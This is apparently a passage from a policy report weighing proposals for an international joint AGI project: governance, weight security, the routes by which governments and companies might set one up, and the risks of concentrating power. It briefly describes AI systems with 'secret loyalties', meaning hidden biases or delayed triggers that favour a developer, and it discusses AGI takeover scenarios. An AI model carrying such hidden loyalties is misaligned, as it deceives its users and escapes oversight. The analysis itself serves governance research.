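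A more ambitious proposal would take most of the world's frontier computing out of national control. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather the computers for training and running advanced AI in a few places, starting with the largest existing data centres. Countries would use the organization's computers to run its models for approved purposes, and it would monitor everything that passed between the models and the outside world. It would begin with a strong executive, modelled on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which managed coal and steel for six countries from 1952. A parliament could dismiss the executive.

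The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and strengthening defences. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could shut down computing even if the executive objected. The computing sites would be far from cities, so that a government could bomb them as a last resort without killing many people. As conditions became more stable, countries would regain control of more of the computing, under quotas that took account of population and need.

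This would solve one problem with MacAskill's switches, because a member that stole the weights would find few chips outside the organisation to run them on. But only countries with the right weapons could bomb the site, so that last resort would protect Russia but not Kenya. The organisation's power would also extend well beyond research, since even its mildest penalty, withdrawing the best models, could affect hospitals and factories in the punished country. The arrangement would also require more of the United States than MacAskill's proposal does. If the quotas followed population alone, the American share of advanced computing would fall from about 75 per cent to about 4 per cent.

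### Secrecy and what outsiders could check

MAGIC would keep its sensitive systems off the internet and divide the work so that each scientist knew only part of it. Its security would include biometric locks, video surveillance, patrols and background checks. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as proof that such secrecy can work, since the US military kept its nature hidden from 1942 to 1946 even though it involved about 130,000 people at its peak. This is a poor example, because the whole world knew about the bomb by August 1945, and the Soviet Union, the most important rival, had known much earlier from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos.

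Physicists outside CERN can check its published work for errors, but researchers outside MAGIC would see only the research it chose to release. They could still study smaller models, and Hausenloy and colleagues would leave some fundamental safety research to them, including work on how models reach their answers. In some versions, MAGIC would give them remote access to computing power and monitor how they used it. Inspectors could monitor the project's data centres like any others, and might be able to use reports from the chips to tell which software was running without seeing the weights.

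None of this would show the public whether the largest model was safe. MAGIC's former scientists would be best able to judge, but their non-disclosure agreements would stop them from talking, and the ban on similar work would keep them from testing their concerns elsewhere.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests internal checks for a closed project, though she has an American government project in mind. A scientist who thought a model was dangerous could use a formal dissent channel, with a representative to keep the scientist's name secret, and would have legal protection as a whistleblower. A team separate from the project's managers would estimate the risk of catastrophe. A board of technical experts would have to approve the project's most important decisions, particularly on training new models. One precedent she gives for urgent warnings is CRITIC, an American system for intelligence reports.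 In its first year, it cut the time reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These checks might work better in a joint project, where a scientist could warn nine governments instead of one. The public would still be uninformed unless the board chose to publish information. Without revealing its methods, the project could publish, for example, how many safety tests a model had failed, how often staff had used the dissent channel and how each government had voted. Neither MAGIC nor Intelsat for AGI includes a commitment to publish this information.

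### How well anyone can protect weights today

Most current work on securing model weights uses the five security levels from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), level 1 security can probably stop amateurs, and level 3 can stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand most ordinary operations by leading intelligence services, and level 5 should withstand most of their top-priority ones. MacAskill's treaty calls for models that nobody can steal "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks", which in practice means level 5.

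Companies have not reached that level. Anthropic's main security standard in late 2025, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered threats from criminals, corporate spies and employees, but covered state programmes only if they used broad, untargeted methods. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a policy paper from May 2026, warns that most frontier companies' security leaves them exposed to highly capable states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring because an intelligence service that had stolen a model would want to keep the theft secret.

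*AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still lists protecting weights against the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Thiergart and colleagues hope to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. They imagine an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of published knowledge and have several years and up to a billion dollars to spend. A company that had prepared should be able to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to, but it can't build the facilities or obtain the hardware at short notice. Their draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), achieving security against the most capable states could take many years.

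Finished models are easier to protect. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that engineers could already build level 5 sites for running trained models, using proven technology such as links that carry data in only one direction. The sites would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors. These restrictions would suit an emergency service better than a laboratory that changes its models every day. A joint project could keep its finished models at such sites while its training sites remained much more exposed.

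All these standards assume that the attacker is an outsider or a disloyal employee. A joint project would also have to protect its model from its own members, some of which have the world's best intelligence services and would have their own citizens on the staff. A government's vetting would not protect the project from that government's own spies.

### Whether one project is easier to secure

Supporters of a single project often argue that it would be easier to guard than several companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers this argument for Western development under close American control. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each and better access to government expertise. But it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier, before its defences were ready. A government could instead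 impose high security standards on several companies and help them comply. The note concludes that the overall effect on security is unclear.

If three companies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27 per cent. A single project would be safer even if the extra attention it drew from thieves doubled its risk to 20 per cent, but not if its risk tripled to 30 per cent. Three companies with 100 people each have 300 employees whom a spy could recruit, while a well-funded national effort might have 1,000. A project with nine member governments would also have nine sets of officials with some access to its secrets.

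Better security would shut out the weakest thieves first, so Forethought expects a single project to do more to keep models from spreading to many groups than to keep them from China. China has the resources to attack a well-defended target and would have more reason to try if it was falling behind. Limiting the spread to other groups is still useful, since a criminal group might be more reckless with a stolen model than a government. But it helps MacAskill's plan less, because that plan needs a clear lead over China so that the project has time to slow down.

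Stealing the best model from an exclusive project would also do more damage than stealing a model from one of several competing companies. The project would lose its monopoly, whereas the company's rivals probably have something similar already.

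## How a joint project could start from today's companies and governments

An exclusive project would have no monopoly until today's leading companies had joined it or stopped competing with it. Hausenloy et al. and MacAskill each suggest how governments might bring this about, and MacAskill has another plan in case governments do nothing until AGI is close. In 2023 OpenAI suggested that governments merge existing companies, presumably including itself, into one project. All of these plans need the United States to agree, and in late 2026 its government was moving in another direction.

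### National bans that grow into a treaty

Hausenloy and colleagues briefly propose that the United States and a few other countries, which together oversee most advanced AI development, would each ban large training runs at home. These bans would become the foundation of an international treaty creating MAGIC. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already offers a draft for the treaty stage, borrowing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

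A government can ban training on its own territory without waiting for other countries. Companies would also have less reason to resist a joint project once they could no longer do the work themselves. But the American government would have to act while MAGIC was only an idea and other countries could still train any model they liked. If the nearest Chinese company caught up within about six months of an American pause, as Scher and colleagues estimate, and the treaty took two years to negotiate, the United States would spend the last eighteen months without a lead. The United States would therefore want China to ban training at about the same time, which would require much of the agreement that the national bans were supposed to produce.

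Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Its history partly supports their sequence, since the United States and a few other countries banned most spray cans containing these chemicals in the late 1970s and the treaty followed in 1987. But manufacturers developed substitutes fairly quickly, whereas MAGIC's substitute would be a safer kind of AI that nobody has yet built. Their example of leaded petrol is stronger, because unleaded petrol was less competitive at first and improved once governments restricted leaded petrol.

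The British government, by contrast, wants other countries to agree on safeguards before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament to act sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If every government waits like this, nobody will take MAGIC's first step.

### Allies who bargain together

MacAskill's plan for an Intelsat for AGI, published by Forethought, starts with campaigners in the United States persuading their government to open talks. Meanwhile, a small group of other democracies forms a coalition, which makes a deal with the US and then invites everyone else to join. He wants the coalition in place before the talks because it would have more bargaining power than its members would separately. If the Dutch government negotiated alone, it might agree to keep supplying chipmaking machines in return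 for a large data centre, and Japan would then have less to bargain with. Together they could hold out for terms none of them would get alone, such as the rule that six of the nine founders must approve major decisions.

One of the allies would have to propose the coalition without knowing whether the others would join, and might annoy Washington for nothing. The coalition would also have to form before its members' chips and machines lost their bargaining value, and most governments don't yet believe that will happen soon.

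### What would bring the United States in

Sharing the cost is the most obvious inducement for the United States, though a weaker one than it sounds. In MacAskill's proposal, the founding countries would invest in proportion to their equity, and the countries that received the 10 per cent reserve would presumably pay nothing. If all the other shares sold and the project raised a trillion dollars, the United States would pay about 578 billion, its eight partners 167 billion and later buyers 256 billion. The United States would save more than 400 billion dollars, but it would pay 58 per cent of the cost for 52 per cent of the profits. An American government that expected AGI to be very profitable, and could raise the money, would do better to pay for the whole project itself.

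MacAskill also expects a joint project to attract American researchers who would hesitate to work for their own government, and to make them more willing to accept strict security. This is plausible but hard to test in advance. He adds that foreign partners would check the power of any single actor. That might appeal to Congress or to American voters, but the president would negotiate the deal, and it would appeal least to a president who wanted that power.

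The supply of chips is a better inducement. The partners could promise the project the first chips off the production line, press ASML and TSMC to expand, and refuse to supply countries that broke the rules. But the United States is already getting some of this cooperation without sharing control of AGI. On 15 November 2026 it signed a declaration on technology and supply-chain security with nine partners, including Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The Netherlands, which makes the chipmaking machines, and Germany, which makes some of their most important parts, didn't sign, so they may still be able to trade their cooperation for a share of control.

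MacAskill also lists threats. The allies could withhold chips and machines from the United States, or supply China instead. They could close their markets to American AI, bar their citizens from working on American projects, or build a rival system, which he compares to Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Some countries might threaten cyber attacks, strikes on data centres or even war.

Closing markets is the most believable of these threats, because Europe already regulates American technology companies, and a government can restrict AI products gradually and reverse the decision later. Withholding chipmaking machines could do more damage, but it would take time to work, because the machines already in factories would keep producing chips. ASML would also lose its customers, and American retaliation is a serious prospect. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a November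 2026 rule that requires a licence to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. Washington could apply the same rule to an ally that withheld equipment.

Supplying China instead would strengthen a government that several of these allies fear more than they fear the United States. Few democracies would forbid their scientists to work abroad, and even fewer would bomb an ally. Building a rival system would cost far more than Europe has secured for its new laboratory.

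MacAskill thinks the threats needn't be very credible because the United States would give up little by accepting. This is a fair reply, and weak threats might be enough to get Japan a minority share in a project that Washington controls. But they would probably not be enough to get the two conditions that protect the partners most, the founders' vote and the shared key to the model weights.

The reasons to join also depend on what American leaders believe about AI. If they think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, other countries will have no reason to threaten anything drastic. If everyone expects an intelligence explosion, the threats become more believable, but American leaders will care less about sharing the cost. MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely in the second case, but that the first case is more likely to happen. He suggests that advocates make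 political leaders more aware of a possible intelligence explosion. But a president who became convinced might start a national project instead.

### A one-month pause when AI reaches a threshold

MacAskill's other plan is designed to work even if governments do little until the danger is obvious. Forethought summarises it as a convention that begins once AI crosses defined capability thresholds. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for a month at that point and would invite other countries to help draft treaties. Any country could send delegates if it had verifiably paused its own work and wasn't stealing model weights.

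A panel of leading experts would decide when the time had come, using tests of AI ability, figures for investment in AI and measures of the wider economy. The moment would have to be early enough that other countries still had some leverage, such as refusing to sell equipment, but late enough that politicians could see the intelligence explosion was near. By then AI systems might also help with the drafting.

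Besides limits on AI itself, the delegates would consider new weapons, the ownership of resources in space and the oceans, how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police, and the rights of digital minds. MacAskill expects people to do most of the drafting beforehand, as they often do for a new constitution. He suggests that the delegates might also agree to continue AI development through an international collaboration, so that the other treaties would still matter after the United States had pulled far ahead.

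The American president would have to act first, by making a promise that a successor could break. MacAskill proposes that machine-learning researchers agree to stop work after the threshold unless the United States keeps the promise. Companies would find it hard to replace their researchers today, but at the threshold AI systems would be about to do much of the research themselves, so the researchers would have the least leverage when they needed it.

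Giving up a month of a six-month lead would be a modest sacrifice. If the lead is only two or three months, as MacAskill accepts it might be, the United States might reasonably refuse. The plan would also fail if progress became explosive within days or weeks, since the delegates would arrive too late. If that took many years, ordinary diplomacy could be enough. MacAskill thinks it will most likely take months or a few years.

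The panel could also wrongly announce an intelligence explosion, which would make governments slower to pause the next time. A commenter on the proposal observed one advantage of doubt, which is that governments that don't expect an intelligence explosion may promise more, since they don't expect to have to keep their promises.

The other countries would be there to give "input", but MacAskill expects the United States to make most of the decisions. He compares the arrangement to the UN Charter, which he says the Americans wrote almost entirely. Brazil or India could present their views, which might be useful, but Washington would have drafted the terms for joining a project afterwards.

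### Folding the companies into one project

In May 2023 Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, published *Governance of superintelligence*. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and wrote that major governments "could set up a project that many current efforts become part of". Alternatively, a collective agreement could limit how much AI capability grew each year. They didn't say who would own the project, what the companies' investors would receive or how governments would vote.

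OpenAI's 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" suggested a joint project but gave steps only for a separate idea, an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Companies would first voluntarily do some of what the agency might later require, and individual countries would then make it law. A joint project could start the same way, with companies sharing staff and safety tests before governments took over. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it.

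The leading company would be the hardest to recruit. A laboratory in fourth place would gain from a merger, but one that expected to build AGI first would be giving up sole ownership for a share. Governments would have to offer it more than its investors do or compel it to join. A government can feasibly compel only companies in its own territory, so in practice only the United States and China could do this. Britain or France could invite OpenAI to join a project but couldn't force it to.

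Besides appealing to patriotism, MacAskill proposes that the project pay for larger training runs than companies could otherwise attempt. Governments could also promise to buy huge numbers of chips years ahead, which would reduce the risk for Nvidia and TSMC, and could commission power plants and relax planning rules for data centres. These offers are attractive to the company that wins the contract, but the others would lose the right to build their best product and could at most buy non-voting shares. A ban limited to dangerous abilities, which MacAskill prefers, would leave them more to sell and probably reduce their opposition.

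*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes a joint project in the form of a company, AGI Corp. Foreign governments and their citizens could buy shares, possibly with a limit of around 20 per cent for any one country. Even rivals of the host country could invest. Cooperating governments would help the company with subsidies, tax breaks and regulatory waivers, and could restrict its competitors' access to chips. AGI Corp would buy up those competitors as they fell behind.

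This route could start with an existing company and no treaty, which makes it the easiest of these to begin. A Saudi or Indian investment fund could buy shares next month if the company were willing to sell. But a government would have to favour one company over all its competitors, who would lobby hard against the plan. Foreign shareholders' rights would also depend on the courts of the company's home country.

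OpenAI's founders doubted that anyone could stop the creation of superintelligence. They wrote that the cost of building it was falling every year and the number of builders was growing, so stopping it would take something like global surveillance, which might still fail. If they are right, a project that absorbs only "many" of the current efforts would face this problem too, because the rest would keep going. Governments would need to either ban training outside the project or adopt the limit on yearly growth that the founders gave as an alternative.

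### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said the two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and have a direct channel for reporting serious incidents.

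US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

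These talks could build some of the trust that MAGIC would need, especially if American and Chinese testers came to accept each other's results. But neither government has offered to limit its own training or to share a model. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that the United States tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met.

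On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and wouldn't allow it, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The ban that MAGIC needs is plainly regulation of this kind. Intelsat for AGI could be a little easier to reconcile with Trump's position, because an American president could present it as an American project with foreign investors. But the president would have to let foreign governments block a deployment, and Trump has shown no sign of wanting that.

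### What the companies proposed

American companies have gone further than their government, though not as far as a joint project. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators and that Altman promised to match it. Amodei's November sequel proposed principles for legislation, including audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

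On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and each company keeps its own models and training plans.

Shared evaluators could help a later merger because they would know how each laboratory works, as would Hassabis's proposed testing body. But agreements to slow down together could also reduce the pressure to merge, because companies that trusted each other to slow down would have less need of a single owner. In their proposals so far, the companies have asked governments to police the race but not to take over development.

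### Middle powers and three separate efforts

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a call by leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI before release. They also suggest that UN members consider a new international body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). It would set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed thresholds, which are close to the trigger for MacAskill's convention. Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands signed, so at least half of the eight partners MacAskill names for the United States already support these proposals. Britain and Japan didn't sign, and neither did the United States, China, France or India.

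Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November that year. According to IBTimes UK, the compact would keep humans in control of AI systems, make developers report risks and incidents, let independent experts assess them, and direct AI towards public benefit. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" that has to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies.

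Neither group proposes to build a frontier model. The European Future AI Initiative, which seven governments started in December 2026, comes closest. Libnanews reports that the states still have to create the laboratory and the consortium that will own it, choose a director and reserve computing time. France helped to found the initiative without having signed the September call, and Britain has joined neither. Australia signed both the September call and the American supply-chain declaration, which suggests that countries can join both groups. A coalition that could bargain with Washington would have to bring these groups together, but nobody has publicly proposed that yet.

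### The time it would take

Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world couldn't wait for his summit before acting, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which thinks AI improving itself without human involvement has become a much closer prospect in recent months, though it remains highly uncertain.

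The table applies the pace of earlier organisations to talks that began in January 2027.

| Organisation | From first proposal or announcement to start | Date at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body | 10 months | November 2027 |
| Intelsat, interim agreements | 3 years and 3 months (1961 to 1964) | April 2030 |
| CERN | about 5 years (1949 to 1954) | around the end of 2031 |
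| International Atomic Energy Agency, from the first UN commission | about 11 years (1946 to 1957) | 2038 |

Only a project set up as quickly as EuroHPC could be ready within Amodei's forecast of one or two years, and EuroHPC is a poor guide because the EU already had the laws and budget to create it. A project that moved as fast as Intelsat would be ready about a month before the end of Hassabis's four-year forecast. OpenAI's founders thought in 2023 that AI might exceed experts in most fields within ten years, which would leave enough time for a project that took as long to set up as CERN, but not one that took as long as the atomic energy agency. If AGI arrives in the 2040s, there would be time for a project at any of these speeds.

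Governments sometimes move faster in an emergency, and Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen up the political agenda since he took office in July. MacAskill recommends working out a good design in advance for this kind of sudden change. A finished text would save months of drafting, though deciding who would have the most power usually took longest in earlier negotiations.

A joint AGI project would probably start fastest the way Intelsat did, with partners signing interim terms after an American company had begun the work. Intelsat's first satellite was on order before the allies signed anything. In an AGI project that started this way, the United States would enter the talks with the researchers, most of the computers and a model in training, and its partners would have to decide quickly whether to accept its offer.

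## Whether a joint project spreads or concentrates authority

Allies who accepted an American offer would get some say over AGI, and in return would help stop anyone else from building it. Whether this spreads authority depends on what would have happened without the project. If one company or government was going to end up with the only superintelligence, sharing it among nine governments would be an improvement. If several regulated companies were going to stay close in capability, merging their work would put far more power in one place.

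### How a project could become a world government

MacAskill and Hadshar consider a project whose governing board has the final say over what its AGI does. They argue that a large enough intelligence explosion would soon turn the AGI into superintelligence, before any rival caught up. With that lead, the project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very quickly, stop others from developing superintelligence and take control of resources in space. A board with that much power would in effect govern the world. The project could give up its power, perhaps by publishing the weights, but nobody could force it to.

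Any of these steps could fail. If developers can't control the AGI, the board will have no authority to share. If progress is slow, or depends on suppliers outside the project, rivals will have time to catch up or intervene. In a footnote to the Forethought proposal, MacAskill writes that he has become more hesitant about an international project since he first drafted the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would make AI systems do what people want.

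MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that a joint project is more likely than a national one to become a world government, although they expect it to be less likely to become a dictatorship if it does. A private company is the least likely of the three to become a world government, because its own government has far more hard power and can monitor, threaten or take over the company. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or stop supplying chipmaking equipment until it shared the weights. A consortium would be harder to stop because it would have more military power, might include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer hostile governments outside.

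The note doesn't weigh these two effects against each other. Suppose a national project had a 25 per cent chance of becoming a world government and a joint project had a 50 per cent chance. If the national project's world government had a 20 per cent chance of turning into an autocracy, the overall risk of a world autocracy would be 5 per cent. The joint project would be safer only if its world government had less than a 10 per cent chance of doing so.

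MacAskill and Hadshar prefer either kind of government project to a company. A company's AGI would by default obey the chief executive or the board, and the chief executive might outwit the directors or ignore them once the AGI worked. Even if the directors kept control, they would answer to the largest shareholders. Company law was not designed to restrain political power, whereas people have long experience of restraining it through democratic government. MacAskill and Hadshar also expect that the government would take over a successful company anyway, hastily and without inviting its allies to join.

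A reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's note replied that democracies lack the relevant experience too, because elected officials have never had a chance to seize so much power so quickly. This is a good objection to a national project, and it also applies to a joint one unless the member governments can restrain one another.

### The chance that leaders collude

MacAskill and Hadshar's model assumes that each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to make the project autocratic. If n independent leaders would have to collude, the chance of an autocracy is 0.2^n, or 0.16 per cent for four. They give no evidence for the 20 per cent, but the benefit of requiring several leaders to collude doesn't depend much on it. If the figure were 40 per cent, requiring four leaders would still reduce the risk to about 2.6 per cent.

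The risk in the model depends on how many leaders must agree, not on how many countries have joined. For the ordinary decisions that the United States can make alone, n is 1 and the risk stays at 20 per cent. Forethought nevertheless describes the core idea of the series as getting most of the benefits of an international project by giving other countries real influence over only a few decisions. The model supports this only if those few decisions include everything a would-be autocrat needs, and they do not include the budget or the training runs.

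In Forethought's full version of the proposal, MacAskill gives another reason to trust a coalition. The median leader of a group of democracies is much less likely to want autocracy than a leader picked at random. This holds if each leader has one vote. For example, if each of nine leaders has an independent 20 per cent chance of wanting an autocracy, the chance that at least five want one is about 2 per cent. But if votes are weighted and the United States holds 52 per cent, the American president is always the median voter on ordinary decisions, so the chance that the median voter wants an autocracy is the chance that the president does.

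A shared shock would undo most of the benefit of having several leaders. If there is a 5 per cent chance of an event that turns them all at once, such as a war or a financial collapse, the risk with four leaders is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^4, or about 5.2 per cent. That is more than thirty times the 0.16 per cent risk without the shock. Adding members would hardly help, because even if all nine founders had to agree, the risk would still be about 5 per cent.

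The partners might also give in to pressure without sharing the president's ambitions. In MacAskill's summary, a major decision needs the agreement of six of the nine founders. The last row of the table covers the case in which each partner has an even chance of going along with an American president who wants an autocracy.

| Who must go along | Assumption | Chance of autocracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
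| The American president | None | 20 |
| Any five of nine leaders with equal votes | Independent | 2.0 |
| Four leaders | Independent | 0.16 |
| Four leaders | A 5 per cent chance of a shared shock | 5.2 |
| The American president and any five of eight partners | Independent | 0.2 |
| The American president and any five of eight partners | Partners give way half the time | 7.3 |

The risks with several leaders are still much lower than 20 per cent, so the partners' vote is useful, though less so than the model implies. Ebenezer Dukakis, commenting on MacAskill and Hadshar's note, suggested designing global governance to survive as many simultaneous failures as possible, especially failures with a common cause. That would favour a more varied group. India's politics, for example, might not fail at the same time as America's, and courts or independent inspectors might still work when heads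 of government failed.

The risk also grows with time. If AGI arrived in 2031 and the members took the full five years to agree permanent terms, they might deal with two American presidents. On the model's figures, there would be a 36 per cent chance that at least one of them had autocratic ambitions.

Competition between separate projects can also make an autocrat need accomplices. Three rival companies with similar AI systems, for example, would have to collude before any of them could dominate the others. The model compares one government with several governments inside one project, and leaves out the case of several projects.

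### One Western project or several

In a 2024 Forethought note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether there should be just one Western AGI project, created by merging the existing projects or closing all but one, and kept under close American control. They think it very unclear whether this would be good or bad, but tentatively conclude that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power.

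The strongest argument for a single project is that it would reduce racing between Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson think the gain may be modest, because teams inside one project could still race each other, and governments could instead use regulation to slow several separate companies. Competition also has some safety benefits. A company may examine its rivals' systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, or build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

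A joint project could either lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling all Western computing might lengthen it and leave more time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to delay the American one, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. A large project would probably also be more bureaucratic. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way of beating China, they would find it harder to pause at the decisive moment, even with a longer lead. The effect on security is also unclear.

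Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The single project would have more resources than any of its predecessors and no Western rival with the expertise to expose what it did wrong. It would be under less pressure to sell good AI services cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker tools to protect their interests. The project and the government would also become closer and less independent of each other, because a president can give one project far more attention than five.

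A particular concern is secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases in an AI system towards its developers or some small group. A model might give advice that subtly favours the group, or contain a hidden instruction that activates later. When several companies build AI, engineers at one have the skill and the motive to look for secret loyalties in another's products, but with a single project, the people best able to find them would mostly work for the organisation that had installed them.

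Checks inside the project could make up for some of this. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and its charter could bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. But Hadshar and Davidson note that these checks would be policies that a government could reverse, whereas companies have to compete to survive. They haven't seen a convincing explanation of what would stop the project from ignoring the checks once it became extremely powerful.

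Some of this would change if nine governments owned the project. It would be less close to Washington, and Japanese or German officials might notice a secret loyalty that American ones had approved. The partners would also have more reason than a president to publish what they found. But the project would still have no competitors for customers to turn to. Under MacAskill's design, the American government could also settle most questions alone, so Hadshar and Davidson's case against centralising applies more than the number of members suggests.

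Supporters of a single project argue that each additional project is another chance to build an AI that nobody can control. If every project had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, the total risk would be 14 per cent with three projects and 26 per cent with six. A single project is also easier to stop, because fewer people have to agree.

More projects also mean more attempts to find a reliable way to control AI. If three companies each had an independent 40 per cent chance of finding one, the chance that at least one would succeed is 78 per cent. That helps only if the successful company shares a very valuable method with its competitors, or if a well-behaved AI can protect people from a badly behaved one. If attack is easier than defence, a single failure could be disastrous, and the critics would be right to want fewer projects.

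Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI below 10 per cent, and concede that a higher figure could reverse their conclusion. They say they could also be wrong if governments fail to regulate several companies or can secure only one, if China lacks the chips to speed up in response, or if somebody designs a single project whose limits hold. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the two.

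One proposed design would limit a central project to training models and testing their safety. It would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. A joint project could use this design, which would leave customers with a choice of suppliers. But the central project would still hold the strongest model and could stop sharing the others.

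Another proposal is a central body that approves large training runs while several companies do the training. Nine governments could run it together. This arrangement would use many of the same institutions and procedures as a joint project without giving anyone the only AGI. But it would have less power to slow the whole field, because any company that paused alone would fall behind the others.

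### Control at home

A project that many countries own could still change who holds power inside each of them. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine what a race to superintelligence would do to the country that won. For the sake of argument, they accept the two assumptions behind such a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If so, nuclear-armed rivals would have reason to attack the leading country's project before it finished. Progress would also have to be extremely fast, which would make it harder to keep control of the system.

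Even a country that avoided both dangers might lose its democracy. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as over foreign armies. A coup would become much easier, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people. Katzke and Futerman add that a project run as a race would be quick and secret, so the public would have no part in deciding how to use the system.

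Joining a coalition only partly protects against leaders abusing power at home. An American president wouldn't need foreign votes to use the project's models to spy on opponents or overrule Congress. The members' promise not to persecute their own people would help little, since the United States could block any vote to enforce it. Ministers and officials would represent the other members, so in each country the executive would gain power that its parliament couldn't easily supervise. The 0.2^n model covers only leaders who plot together, but a project could also go wrong because each leader ignored what the others were doing at home.

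Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence, and to verify that neither does. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does too. In their example, both score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth.

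That result depends on assigning a low value to winning alone. If a government valued it at 9 instead of 2, p would have to be above one half, and inspections would have to be good enough to make that believable. MacAskill's coalition is partly an attempt to make winning safer for democracy. If it succeeded, winning would also become more attractive, which would make an agreement with China harder to reach. A coalition that excluded China would threaten it at least as much as an American project would, because the coalition would control more of the chip supply chain.

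### Insiders who mean well

People inside a successful project could keep control of it without wanting to be dictators. If they had built a safe AGI, they might sincerely believe that they were best placed to look after it. Every possible successor could seem riskier to them, whether a newly elected government, a divided board or a UN in which dictatorships vote. They could then repeatedly delay handing over power for the sake of safety.

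One of MacAskill and Hadshar's arguments could help these insiders. They point out that most beings with moral status will live in the future, and that neither a coalition of democracies nor a worldwide democracy would represent those future beings, animals or digital minds. They conclude that admitting all the remaining countries would gain less than it seems. But insiders could use the same premise to argue that elections shouldn't count for much either, since voters don't represent the future and the project's staff have thought harder about it.

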